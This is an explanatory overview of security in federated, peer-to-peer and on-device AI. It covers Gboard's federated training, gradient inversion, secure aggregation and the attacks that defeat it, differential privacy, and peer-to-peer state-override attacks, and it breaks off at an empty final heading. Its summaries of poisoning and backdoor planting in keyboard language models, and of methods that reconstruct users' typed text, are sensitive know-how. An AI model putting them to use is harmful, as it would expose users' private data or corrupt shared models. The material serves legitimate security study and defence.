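# Security of distributed and on-device AI systems and their model update channels

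## Three ways to arrange an AI system, and what each has to send

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can run on a company's servers, on a group of computers that belong to different people, or on the user's own phone or laptop. The choice determines what has to cross a network. A chat service on a company's servers receives its users' questions. Computers that share one model send each other half-finished calculations. A phone with its own model needs a complete copy of it and, some months later, a newer one. Somebody may be able to read, change or hold back anything that crosses a network, and the security of distributed and on-device AI is about these attacks and the defences against them. Much of the subject concerns the update channel, which is everything a new version of a model passes through between its publisher and the devices that will run it.

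### Weights, training, inference and activations

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which calculate in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are the multipliers in those sums, and they determine what the model does. Papers usually call them parameters, so a "3-billion-parameter model" has about 3 billion weights.

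A model's weights come from training rather than from a programmer's choices. *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025) describes training as a loop in which the model processes examples with known answers and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error, until the error falls below a set threshold. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed while an input, such as a photograph or a question, enters at the first layer and a prediction or an answer comes out at the last. Language models process text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and write their answers one token at a time.

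Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They exist only while the model is processing an input, but they derive from that input, so they are sensitive when it is private. Training also produces gradients, numbers that give the direction in which to move each weight. Training needs more computing power than inference because each example passes forward through the layers and its error then passes back.

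### Three arrangements and their mixtures

In client-server AI, many devices connect to one central operator. In a chat service, for example, the operator runs the model, and the user's device mostly sends text and displays the reply. An operator can also coordinate training through federated learning, in which devices train a model on their own data and send back only the resulting changes to the model.

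In peer-to-peer AI, the participants exchange training changes or partial results directly. Each may hold a full copy of the model, or just a few layers, in which case it passes its activations to whoever holds the next few. The security firm NCC Group compares such networks to BitTorrent, the file-sharing system. Its *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) explains that these networks often depend on an index server, which tells each participant where to find the others.

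In on-device AI, the user's device stores and runs the model. The device needs a network only to receive the model and later versions of it.

Real products mix these arrangements. Apple's third generation of models, from June 2026, has two that run on the device, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and three that run on servers, one of them on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud. *AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, part of 3GPP's standards for mobile networks, provides for a phone to run the early layers of a model and send the activations to a server, which runs the rest. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI on and near users' devices, treats cloud and device as two ends of a continuum.

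Peer-to-peer projects also tend to keep a central component. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Each contributor's machine held at most one of the model's seven stages, but a single gatekeeper program decided which machines could join. The system in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) first split one model's layers across several institutions. Its builders then replaced that design with a central server, partly because each institution could then make only outgoing connections and leave its firewall unchanged.

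### What travels, how often, and how large it is

Sending text takes little data. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that opening prompts in a public collection of chatbot conversations average 267 tokens and replies average 311. At roughly four characters of English per token, that is about 1 KB in each direction per question. Requests to summarise a scientific paper average nearly 7,000 tokens, or about 28 KB. *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a set of requests modelled on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in which 80% are below 2,000 tokens and the longest reach 64,000. A request of 64,000 tokens is around a quarter of a megabyte, smaller than many photographs.

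Training changes are much larger, because they contain a number for every weight. A phone can train a model with 10 million weights, and at 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, the changes come to 40 MB. In each training round for which the server selects it, the phone downloads the current model, which is another 40 MB, trains it, and sends back the changes. If 1,000 phones take part in a round, the server receives 40 GB.

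For large models this would be impractical without compression. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that peers trained over ordinary internet connections. Uncompressed, one peer's changes would take 288 GB. Each peer therefore trained alone for 30 steps before sending anything, and then sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096. Each value sent took 14 bits, 2 for the value itself and 12 for its position. This reduced each block of 4,096 values from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and the whole transfer to about 2 GB.

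Peers that split a model by layers send activations instead. If the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, a token's activation is 8,192 bytes, about 8 KB. The 267-token prompt from above is 1 KB as text, but its activations take 2.2 MB at each transfer between machines, and each token of the answer adds another 8 KB. A home connection of 100 megabits per second carries 8 KB in under a millisecond. Delay is the harder constraint in inference, because each new token must pass through all the machines in turn and a round trip over the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Volume also matters in training, where many examples are sent together. Avraham and colleagues put the traffic at hundreds of megabits per batch before they compressed it about a hundredfold.

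An on-device system sends nothing when it answers a question. Its traffic consists of infrequent, large downloads. A model with three billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 GB. Apple (2025) compressed an on-device model of about that size to 2 bits per weight, which would halve the figure. The built-in models in Google's Chrome browser take up about 4 GB once installed, Android Authority reports, and need about 20 GB of free space to download. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser checks for a new version of the main model every time it starts, and checks daily for new versions of the small add-on weights that adapt the model to particular tasks.

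### Two things called a "model update"

The literature uses "model update" both for what participants send while a model is in training and for a new version sent out to users. Wingarz and colleagues use both senses in a single paper. They use the first when they warn that "recurring model updates can leak sensitive information" about training data, and the second when they discuss the difficulty of "ensuring consistent model updates across diverse edge devices".

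A local update is the change to a model that a participant computes from its own data and sends to a server or to peers. It can reveal information about the person who sent it. The system usually averages it with many others, so a false update has to outweigh the genuine ones. A model release is a new version of a model, or of the data it relies on, that a publisher sends to the devices that will use it. It contains nothing about the person who receives it, but every device installs the same release, so one successful alteration can reach them all.

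The system in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* sends only the differences from the last shared model over long-distance links. Chrome instead downloads the complete model each time, because the weights can change so much between versions that computing and applying the differences would be slow.

### Who can read, alter or withhold what is sent

Security engineers usually divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), a report from the EU-funded SPATIAL project, defines these aims for AI systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read something, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that it is there when needed.

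The operator of a chat service can ordinarily read every prompt, because network encryption ends at the operator's server. It can also change or withhold answers. Marchal and colleagues consider a complete takeover of a reputable provider's server unlikely, and worry more about a provider that runs the service correctly but quietly reads what passes through. An operator that coordinates training across many devices sees local updates but no raw data, though it can try to reconstruct the data from the updates. Any participant can send a false local update, but withholding one achieves little because the server can pick another device from a large pool.

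If peers swap local updates, many strangers can attempt the reconstruction that only the server could attempt in a centralized system. If they split the model by layers, the holder of the first layers can read the input and the holder of the last can read the output. NCC Group adds that whoever controls the index server could assign those positions to their own machines. The machines in between probably see something meaningful too. Marchal and colleagues thought they would not, but the 8 KB activation sent for each token has room for 65,536 bits, and identifying one token in a vocabulary of 262,000, the size used for Covenant-72B, takes only 18.

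A split model is also fragile. One altered activation corrupts every later step, and if one machine stops responding, the calculation stops unless another machine holds the same layers. For this reason, several machines in Agora held each stage.

With on-device AI, the prompt stays on the device, and the publisher sees neither questions nor answers. The device's owner has the weights and can copy or modify them unless the device prevents it. So can a thief or malware with enough access. Only the release is still exposed on the network. The publisher can change it, as can anyone who has taken control of the update channel, while someone with access only to the network connection can block it. A local model can also become unavailable. For example, Chrome deletes its model when disk space runs low, even in the middle of a session.

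### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a very different one, and there is no known practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A device that has the correct hash of a 1.5 GB model can check its download by hashing it and comparing 32 bytes. This check is reliable only if the hash the device has is authentic. If the file and the hash come from the same web page, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace both.

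A digital signature deals with this using a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and puts the matching public key on devices beforehand, for instance inside the operating system. To sign a release, the publisher computes its hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it, so the file can safely travel through untrusted servers. A valid signature shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the file is good or recent. Last year's release still has a valid signature, even if it has a fault that is now widely known.

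Encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but an ordinary processor works on readable data, and the machine's administrator can usually access it. A trusted execution environment protects data during processing by keeping it in a hardware-isolated area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. A server could process a prompt there without revealing it to the server's owner, and a phone could run a model there without revealing the weights to the phone's owner. Both uses require trusting the chip's manufacturer and the software inside the area. Researchers have broken several such designs, some by measuring side effects such as timing or power use.

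Remote attestation lets a user's device check what software a remote machine is running before sending it any data. The machine's hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads and signs them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user's device compares these hashes with those of the versions it accepts. If they match, the device encrypts its data so that only that software, on that machine, can decrypt it. Somebody still has to inspect the software to determine whether it is trustworthy, because attestation only identifies it.

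### Whether one arrangement is safer

Marchal and colleagues compared central and distributed versions of both training and inference and concluded that "no one paradigm is better from a security standpoint". For example, they argue that if a central server holds all the training data, one break-in exposes everything. Spreading the data over many machines means each break-in exposes less, but there are more machines to break into and most have weaker protection.

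The comparison is based on who has access to what and includes no measured rates of attack, so it can show that no arrangement is best in every respect, but not that the risks are equal. The report's own requirements also tend to favour a centralised arrangement, because they include keeping the number of parties to a minimum and isolating the model from its clients as far as possible. NCC Group, in work that Google commissioned, is more direct about peer-to-peer arrangements, and recommends spreading a model over many machines only where privacy and integrity are not critical, or where one entity owns all the machines.

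How the three arrangements rank depends largely on whose secrets need protecting. A user who wants to keep prompts private would rank on-device AI first, while a company that wants to keep its weights private would rank it near the bottom. In the table, a party must be trusted if it could read, alter or withhold something important without breaking into any system.

| Arrangement | Item exchanged | Party who must be trusted |
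|---|---|---|
| Client-server, inference | Prompts and answers, about 1 KB each in a short chat | The operator |
| Client-server, training | Local updates and copies of the shared model, 40 MB each for 10 million weights at 32 bits | The operator, with what local updates reveal; the participants, to send honest ones |
| Peer-to-peer, whole copies | Local updates, about 2 GB per peer every 30 steps in Covenant-72B | The other peers, and whoever admits them or selects their updates |
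| Peer-to-peer, split model | Activations, about 8 KB per token at each hand-over | Holders of the first and last layers, for privacy; every holder, for a correct result; the index server |
| On-device | Model releases, about 1.5 GB for 3 billion weights at 4 bits | The publisher and whoever holds its signing key; the device's owner, if the weights are secret |

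## Phone keyboards trained through a central server

Gboard is Google's keyboard app for Android phones. It suggests the next word, corrects mistakes and completes phrases, using small language models stored on the phone. The best training material for these models is what people type, which includes private messages, notes and searches. Google has therefore trained them with federated learning, in which phones send a central server only their local updates. Google introduced the method in 2016 and first tried it in Gboard in 2017.

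Google has since begun to change this arrangement. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, already in production for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted text and protected hardware on Google's servers trains the model. Most of the new system's features address weaknesses in the older one.

### One round of training

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the older system, in which Google trains separate models for different languages and countries. Each model has 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, depending on its vocabulary, so a copy takes about 10 to 26 MB at 32 bits per weight. A phone can take part in training only while it is charging and on an unmetered network.

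At the start of a round, the server sends the current weights to a group of eligible phones. Each phone trains the model on its stored text in several small steps. Its local update is the new weights minus the weights it received. Once at least 6,500 phones have returned updates, the server averages them and adds the average to the current weights. The next round starts from the resulting weights. Xu and colleagues report on models that took between 430 and 3,600 rounds.

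This procedure is federated averaging. If w stands for the current weights, Δᵢ for the update from phone i and nᵢ for the number of training examples on that phone, the new weights are:

w′ = w + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₘΔₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Gboard counts every phone equally, so the fraction becomes a plain average, (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ) / m. Suppose the updates from three phones change one weight by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.2, so a weight of 1.3 becomes 1.5.

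### What a single update reveals

Security researchers call a server operator "honest but curious" if it follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. Such an operator can try to reconstruct a phone's training text from its local update, an attack called gradient inversion.

Typed text is unusually easy to recover from a keyboard model's updates. The model's last layer has an entry for each word in its dictionary, and training on a sentence raises the entries for the words in it and lowers all the others. Suliman and Leith demonstrated this early on in *Two Models are Better than One* (2022), using a model they had extracted from the Gboard app. When they trained it on the sentence "learning online is not so private", exactly six of the 9,502 entries rose. Neither combining up to 256 sentences in one update nor adding training steps gave much protection. They could often recover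 the word order too, because a model that has just trained on a sentence tends to predict it.

The researchers generated these updates from four-word sentences in a public collection of text messages, so no real user's typing was involved. The method also cannot recover words outside the model's dictionary, such as unusual names, because the model treats them all as one "unknown" word.

Larger language models leak in another way. When a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, each column of the resulting gradient is a weighted sum of the activations of the tokens in the text. If there are fewer tokens than numbers in each activation, these sums occupy only part of the possible space, and few tokens other than the real ones fit in it. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) used this to reconstruct Wikipedia text from the gradients of two Google models. They scored the results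 with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the reconstruction shares with the original. On Gemma-3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, the score stayed above 70% after they added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001 to the gradients. The best earlier attack recovered almost nothing from noisy gradients. On the smaller EmbeddingGemma, the score was 60% with as many as 16 sequences in a batch.

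Their attack assumes that the client shares the gradient of a single batch. Many studies make the same assumption, as *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) points out, but real systems let each phone train for several steps before sharing an update, which makes reconstruction much harder. The extra steps offer Gboard little protection, since Suliman and Leith's word recovery worked about as well after many steps as after one.

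For images, however, the evidence suggests that training data is hard to reconstruct from model updates. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked modern image classifiers and three object detectors, giving the attacker the correct labels in advance. All three detectors resisted when clients trained in the usual way, but one, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients trained with the model in inference mode. They conclude that reconstruction is improbable in modern systems, even when an update comes from a single image. A generative model trained on similar images can make such attacks considerably stronger, but their attacker did not have one. They also leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of data.

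Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the weights might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the pilot went no further. The strongest results on such exposure concern the kind of model keyboards use, so a keyboard's local update deserves the same protection as the text itself.

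### Masks that cancel in the sum

The server needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets it learn this sum without learning any single update. Every pair of phones shares a secret, from which both derive the same random-looking numbers, called a mask. One phone in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, give the value that phone i sends as:

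yᵢ = vᵢ + Σ G(sᵢⱼ) over all j after i − Σ G(sⱼᵢ) over all j before i

Here vᵢ is the phone's update, sᵢⱼ is the secret it shares with phone j, and G is a generator that expands a short secret into one number for each weight.

The three phones from the earlier example illustrate this. Their updates, in tenths, are 2, −1 and 5. Suppose A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 88. The last two columns of the table show an attack on the same phones.

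| Phone | Update | Masks | Sent to server | Update if B and C get an altered model | Sent to server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +40 +17 | 59 | 2 | 59 |
| B | −1 | −40 +88 | 47 | 0 | 48 |
| C | 5 | −17 −88 | −100 | 0 | −105 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Without the attack, the server receives 59, 47 and −100, which add up to the true total of 6. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so a masked value on its own looks completely random. If a phone drops out, its masks no longer cancel, but the full protocols can correct for this as long as enough phones remain.

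Gboard used secure aggregation for few of its models. In 2022, Suliman and Leith knew of no real deployment. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported using it for two models, US English and Spain Spanish, and found that training was notably slower with it. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, list the same two models as using it, out of more than 30.

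Even a correct sum can reveal training text. Every participant receives each new model, so a dishonest one can subtract the previous version to get the average of everyone's updates. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers some sentences from this average, subtracts their contribution and searches the remainder for more. It recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word, with no false ones. The averages contained up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the length of its internal activations). Gboard's model has a hidden dimension of 670, so the same ratio would be 2,680 tokens. A round with 6,500 phones would exceed that even if each contributed a single word, so the result is more worrying for small groups, such as a few hospitals.

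### Different models for different phones

The protocol also assumes that the server cannot influence the updates, but in federated learning each update depends on the model that the phone received. Pasquini and colleagues showed how a malicious server could exploit this. In the attack in the table, the server sends phone A the genuine model and phones B and C an altered one on which training changes nothing, so their updates are zero. Phones B and C still send their masks, so all the masks cancel and the sum is phone A's update, 2. The server can then attempt gradient inversion on it.

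This attack works with any number of phones, even if the aggregation protocol is perfect. B and C could notice that their training had no effect, so Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that is harder to detect. The server alters the target's model so that two chosen weights change during training only if a particular example is in the target's data. It disables only those two weights in everyone else's copy, so any change in them must come from the target. The researchers tested this version on an image classifier with three public image collections, using 50 target images in each set-up. It detected every target image that was present, and its overall accuracy was about 99% with up to 128 images per batch and above 96% in the worst case. These results date from 2021, but the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still treats the attack as a severe risk.

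Each round's broadcast is therefore a model release in its own right, and phones need a way to check that they all received the same one. The publisher's digital signature is not enough, because a dishonest operator can sign two different versions. Pasquini and colleagues propose two remedies:

- Each phone signs a hash of the model it received, and the phones compare hashes through the server, which cannot forge their signatures. This can require an extra exchange of messages, which is a burden when phones often go offline.
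- Each phone derives its masks from both the shared secret and the model it received. If A has a different model from B and C, the masks it shares with them no longer match. For example, B might subtract 63 where A added 40, and C might subtract 5 where A added 17. The server would then get 2 + 40 + 17 − 63 − 5 = −9, which reveals nothing about A's update.

Both remedies require phones to know each other's genuine public keys. Otherwise the operator could fill a round with 6,499 invented phones and subtract their known updates to get the only real phone's update. Suliman and Leith object that if Google runs both the server and the directory of keys, users still have to trust Google. Checking that every phone received the same model also cannot detect a harmful model that the server sends to everyone.

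### Noise and Google's privacy budgets

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in whether one phone's data is included, M the whole training procedure and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε, the privacy budget, is small, the results are almost equally likely with or without that phone. The term δ allows for a very small probability that the limit fails.

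Gboard achieves this in two steps. Each phone clips its update, shrinking it if its overall size exceeds a fixed limit. The server then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. For British English, Xu and colleagues used a limit of 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 35, or 7 times the limit. One phone could therefore shift the sum by at most 5, far less than the typical noise on a single weight. Averaging divides this noise by 6,500, so the model can still learn what many phones have in common. A timer also keeps each phone from taking part too often, because every additional round reveals a little more.

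Xu and Zhang published privacy budgets for more than 30 models, all with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. The last column shows how much more likely one phone's data can make a result, ignoring δ.

| Gboard model | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain, first version (2022) | 8.9 | about 7,300 |
| Spanish in Spain, after changes to training | 5.37 | about 215 |
| Spanish in Spain, with a better noise method | 3.42 | about 31 |
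| Portuguese in Brazil (2024) | 0.994 | 2.7 |
| Weakest published budget (2024) | 13.69 | about 880,000 |

They consider guarantees reasonable at an ε of about 10 and strong at 1. A factor of 880,000 is a very weak guarantee, but it is a worst-case limit, and they cite audits suggesting that the models are more private in practice. Strong guarantees require many phones. For the Brazilian model, Google used more than 12,000 phones in each round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. In the 2023 results, Portugal had the smallest population, about 830,000 phones, and the weakest privacy guarantee of the next-word models.

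The noise protects against people who have the finished model and against participants who compare successive versions. It does not protect an update from the server, which adds the noise and could leave it out. Phones could add noise before sending their updates, but each would then need to add enough to hide its update on its own. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice as one between excessive noise on every device and trust in the provider. In Suliman and Leith's tests, noise strong enough to prevent reconstruction also made the model useless.

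### Phones that send false updates

Poisoning is the opposite problem, in which someone who controls a number of phones uses them to attack the shared model. The attacker might try to make the keyboard worse for everyone, or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a chosen trigger. For example, a keyboard with a backdoor could suggest a particular company's name after a certain phrase.

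Researchers disagree about how serious a threat malicious clients pose. Valadi and colleagues cite several studies in which a small fraction of malicious clients could poison a shared model. They also cite Shejwalkar and colleagues, who tested published attacks under realistic training conditions and found several much less effective than originally reported.

Gboard's settings give a rough idea of what an attacker could do. Without a limit on update size, one phone among 6,500 could move the average by any amount. With the limit of 5 used for British English, it can move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008, per round. If 1% of the phones in a round were malicious, together they could move it by up to 0.05. The timer also kept phones out for two to six days after each contribution, so a sustained attack would need many phones. A backdoor for a rare phrase may need less influence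 over the average, because few honest updates would counteract it.

Robust averaging makes the server less sensitive to extreme updates. A simple version uses the median instead of the mean. If a fourth phone joins the three from the earlier example and sends 100, the mean jumps from 0.2 to 25.15, while the median only moves from 0.2 to 0.35. But the median also discounts updates from honest people who write unusually, such as speakers of a minority dialect.

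Robust averaging conflicts with secure aggregation. The server has to compare individual updates to find a median or reject an outlier, but secure aggregation hides them. The server also cannot check that a phone has respected the size limit. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, phones clip their own updates before masking them, and a dishonest phone can skip this step. The wrap-around number has to be large enough for the sum of all the updates, so one phone can submit a value about as large as the maximum combined total from all 6,500 honest phones. Researchers have designed protocols that combine secure aggregation with some protection against malicious updates, and Pasquini and colleagues list two examples. The alternative is to check updates in hardware that even the server's operator cannot see into.

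### Training inside attested hardware

Google first used trusted execution environments in Gboard to discover words missing from its dictionaries, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes. With the system that Daly and colleagues present, Google also uses them for training. Phones no longer calculate updates but upload their encrypted training text to Google's servers, where trusted execution environments built on AMD and Intel processors decrypt it and train on it.

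Before uploading anything, a phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in protected hardware. The phone checks that a public log contains the key service's software and an access policy, which includes the complete training program and the hashes of the software that may run it. The phone then encrypts its text and binds it to that policy. The key service releases the decryption key only to machines whose remote attestation matches the policy. Google receives the trained model with noise added, and outsiders can read the program to check how it adds the noise.

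Google could still try to cancel the noise by running the same round repeatedly and averaging the results. To prevent this, the key service records how far each training run has progressed. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can resume from a point saved after round 200, but not from an earlier one, so it cannot release the round 200 model a second time with different noise.

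The attack with different models no longer applies to training, because phones receive no model to train. Instead, they check that the policy is in the public log, where anyone can see it. Poisoning is also harder, because the attested program computes the update and enforces the size limit. A dishonest phone can still upload invented text, but it can no longer submit arbitrary numbers as an update or skip the limit. The program could also compare phones with one another, which secure aggregation prevents, although Daly and colleagues do not describe such a check.

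The new system also reaches more phones. While the older system trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Most of the others never received any work. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Because the text is already on the servers, the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly over the training, which reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy.

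Daly and colleagues compared an English model from the new system with the production model at the time, using 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that users had to correct were about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The zCDP privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which corresponds to an ε of at most about 8.3 before and 4.7 after, at the same δ as above. The new privacy guarantee is clearly stronger for English, but still weaker than the Brazilian model's from 2024. So far the system has trained only models of up to 10 million weights, and much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

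The change also gives up the original promise of federated learning, that typed text stays on the phone. Google's researchers had already redefined the term in 2024 around users' control over their data and what happens to it. If the hardware protection fails, an attacker gets the text itself instead of updates calculated from it. For keyboard models this is a smaller loss than it seems, because Suliman and Leith recovered a lot of text from updates.

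Users still have to trust that AMD and Intel designed their chips correctly, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current ones have known weaknesses, including side channels such as timing. They also depend on someone competent reading the published programs, because each program has to anonymize its own results. Google can also load unpublished steps that process each user's data separately, although auditors can see how the program uses the results. The operator can see which uploads go into each round, but not what they contain. Decryption keys are supposed to expire after a set period, 30 days in one example, but the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis. Users also rely on the phone's software to carry out the checks before it uploads anything, and that software comes from Google and can change with an update.

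## Training between peers without a server

Peer-to-peer training has no central operator, unlike Gboard, whose users have to trust Google. Each participant, or peer, exchanges models with a few others, called its neighbours, and what one peer learns spreads through the network over many rounds. Researchers have often argued or assumed that this is better for privacy because no single party receives everyone's updates.

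Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) tested this claim in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* and concluded that removing the server brings no security advantage and lets ordinary users attack one another. Other researchers have since published proofs and experiments in favour of decentralisation, as well as new attacks on it.

### One round of D-PSGD

The study uses D-PSGD (decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent), a 2017 method that resembles most others in the field. All peers start with the same weights. In each round, every peer does three things:

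1. It trains its model on a random batch of its own data, which moves the weights a small step.
2. It sends the resulting model to each neighbour and receives theirs.
3. It averages its own model with the ones it received and keeps the result.

If wᵥ stands for the weights of peer v, gᵥ for the gradient on its batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, then the peer sends uᵥ and ends the round with wᵥ′:

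uᵥ = wᵥ − η gᵥ

wᵥ′ = (sum of u over v and its neighbours) / (number of neighbours + 1)

This repeated averaging is called gossip averaging. The peers' models drift apart early in training and later converge on a single model. If every peer had all the others as neighbours, each average would include every peer's model, and the method would give the same result as federated averaging on a server.

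### Why nearby peers learn the most

Pasquini and colleagues illustrate the effect of distance with a chain of five users, here called A to E. An update from E takes four rounds to reach A. D averages three models (its own, C's and E's), so E's update has a weight of 1/3 in D's model. C and B also average three models each, which reduces the weight to 1/9 and then 1/27. A has only one neighbour and averages two models, so the update reaches A with a weight of 1/54.

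The table tracks all five users' updates from a single round and gives each update's share in A's model as they spread.

| User | After one round | After four rounds | Eventually | With a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 31% | 15% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 37% | 23% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| D | 0% | 8% | 23% | 20% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 15% | 20% |

The shares even out, but the users train again in every round, so the newest updates in A's model always come mostly from A and B. A also sends its model to B before averaging dilutes its latest update. B therefore receives a model that disproportionately reflects A's data, whereas a participant in federated learning sees only an average over all participants.

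Adding connections makes each model less personal, because each average then covers more users. But each user also receives more individual models and can compare them. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this conflict is built into decentralised learning, because any change to the network that reduces one leak makes the other worse.

### What an attacker could read

The researchers trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on the public photo collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. They arranged the peers in several kinds of network. In a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, 36 peers had four neighbours each. In random regular networks, 36 peers had between 3 and 24 neighbours each. In a social network, 32 users had an average of 5.74 neighbours each. For comparison, the researchers ran federated averaging with the same number of users, all of whom took part in every round.

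A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular example was in someone's training data. The study's version relies on models being more confident about examples they have already seen, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Until the peers' models converged, the attack worked better on a neighbour's model than on the shared model in federated learning. It worked even when the peers' average model showed no overfitting, meaning that the model was as accurate on new images as on its training images. The study gives these results as curves without exact values, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. More neighbours reduced the leak. Enlarging the torus to 64 or 128 peers increased it, as did training for two or three steps between exchanges.

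Gradient inversion requires the target's gradient, but a peer sends only its trained model. To recover the gradient, the attacker has to subtract the target's weights before training from the model it sends. The attacker can easily find those earlier weights in the first round, when all peers start with the same ones, and after the models have converged. Between those points, the attacker can calculate them if it is connected to all of the target's neighbours, because the target's starting weights are the average of models that the attacker received a round earlier. Researchers used this method to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images in batches of 16, with the same quality that a curious federated server would get. The attacker needs to be connected to the target for only two consecutive rounds, and can often identify the target's neighbours from the models it receives.

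### What an attacker could change

In a torus network, each peer averages its own model with those of its four neighbours, so each neighbour supplies a fifth of the result. One phone among Gboard's 6,500 has 1/1,300 as much influence.

Without a limit on the size of the values it sends, a neighbour can have much more influence than its equal share. Suppose a target and two honest neighbours have values of 1.3, 1.1 and 1.2 for some weight. If an attacker sends 32.4, the average of the four is 9, and the attacker could produce any other average by sending a different number. An attacker who knows the other models can do this for every weight and so replace the target's whole model with one it chooses. Pasquini and colleagues call this a state-override attack. It works best if the attacker sends its model last. When everyone had to send at the same time, the attacker used the previous round's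 models and still controlled at least 98.7% of the target's model.

This gives the attacker the power of a malicious federated learning server. The researchers used it to install weights that make gradients contain more information about the training images, then reconstructed STL10 images from batches of 64. An attacker could also install a backdoor or ruin the model.

A simpler attack sends the target's own contribution back to it, so its model overfits and reveals more. The main text reports a fourfold increase in overfitting, and the appendix puts the target's overfitting at about ten times that of other users. A participant in federated learning cannot do this because the server never sends them an individual update.

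### The cost of matching a server

Only one party in a federated system is powerful enough to carry out these attacks, but in a peer-to-peer network where users choose their own neighbours, anyone can become that powerful by making enough connections. Secure aggregation would stop most of the attacks, but a sum of only five models hides each one poorly. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that peers get the same protection as federated users only if they combine secure aggregation with a fully connected network.

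If each of 100 peers sends its model to all the others, each round takes 9,900 messages, compared with 400 if each peer sends only to four neighbours. With a server, a round takes 200 messages, one to and one from each participant. The table is based on a model of 10 million weights, or 40 MB.

| Arrangement of 100 participants | Messages per round | Total traffic | Models the busiest machine sends and receives |
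|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each | 400 | 16 GB | 8 |
| Fully connected | 9,900 | 396 GB | 198 |
| Central server | 200 | 8 GB | 200 |

The sparse network sends more data in total than the server arrangement, but it avoids a bottleneck, which is one of the main reasons to decentralise. In a fully connected network, every peer carries almost as much load as a central server would, and the cryptography for secure aggregation adds to it.

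An attacker who controls two peers can defeat even this protection. If one peer receives a sum that includes the target's model and the other receives the same sum without it, subtracting the second from the first gives the target's model. In a fully connected network, the second peer can get such a sum by pretending that the target has dropped out.

### The case for decentralisation

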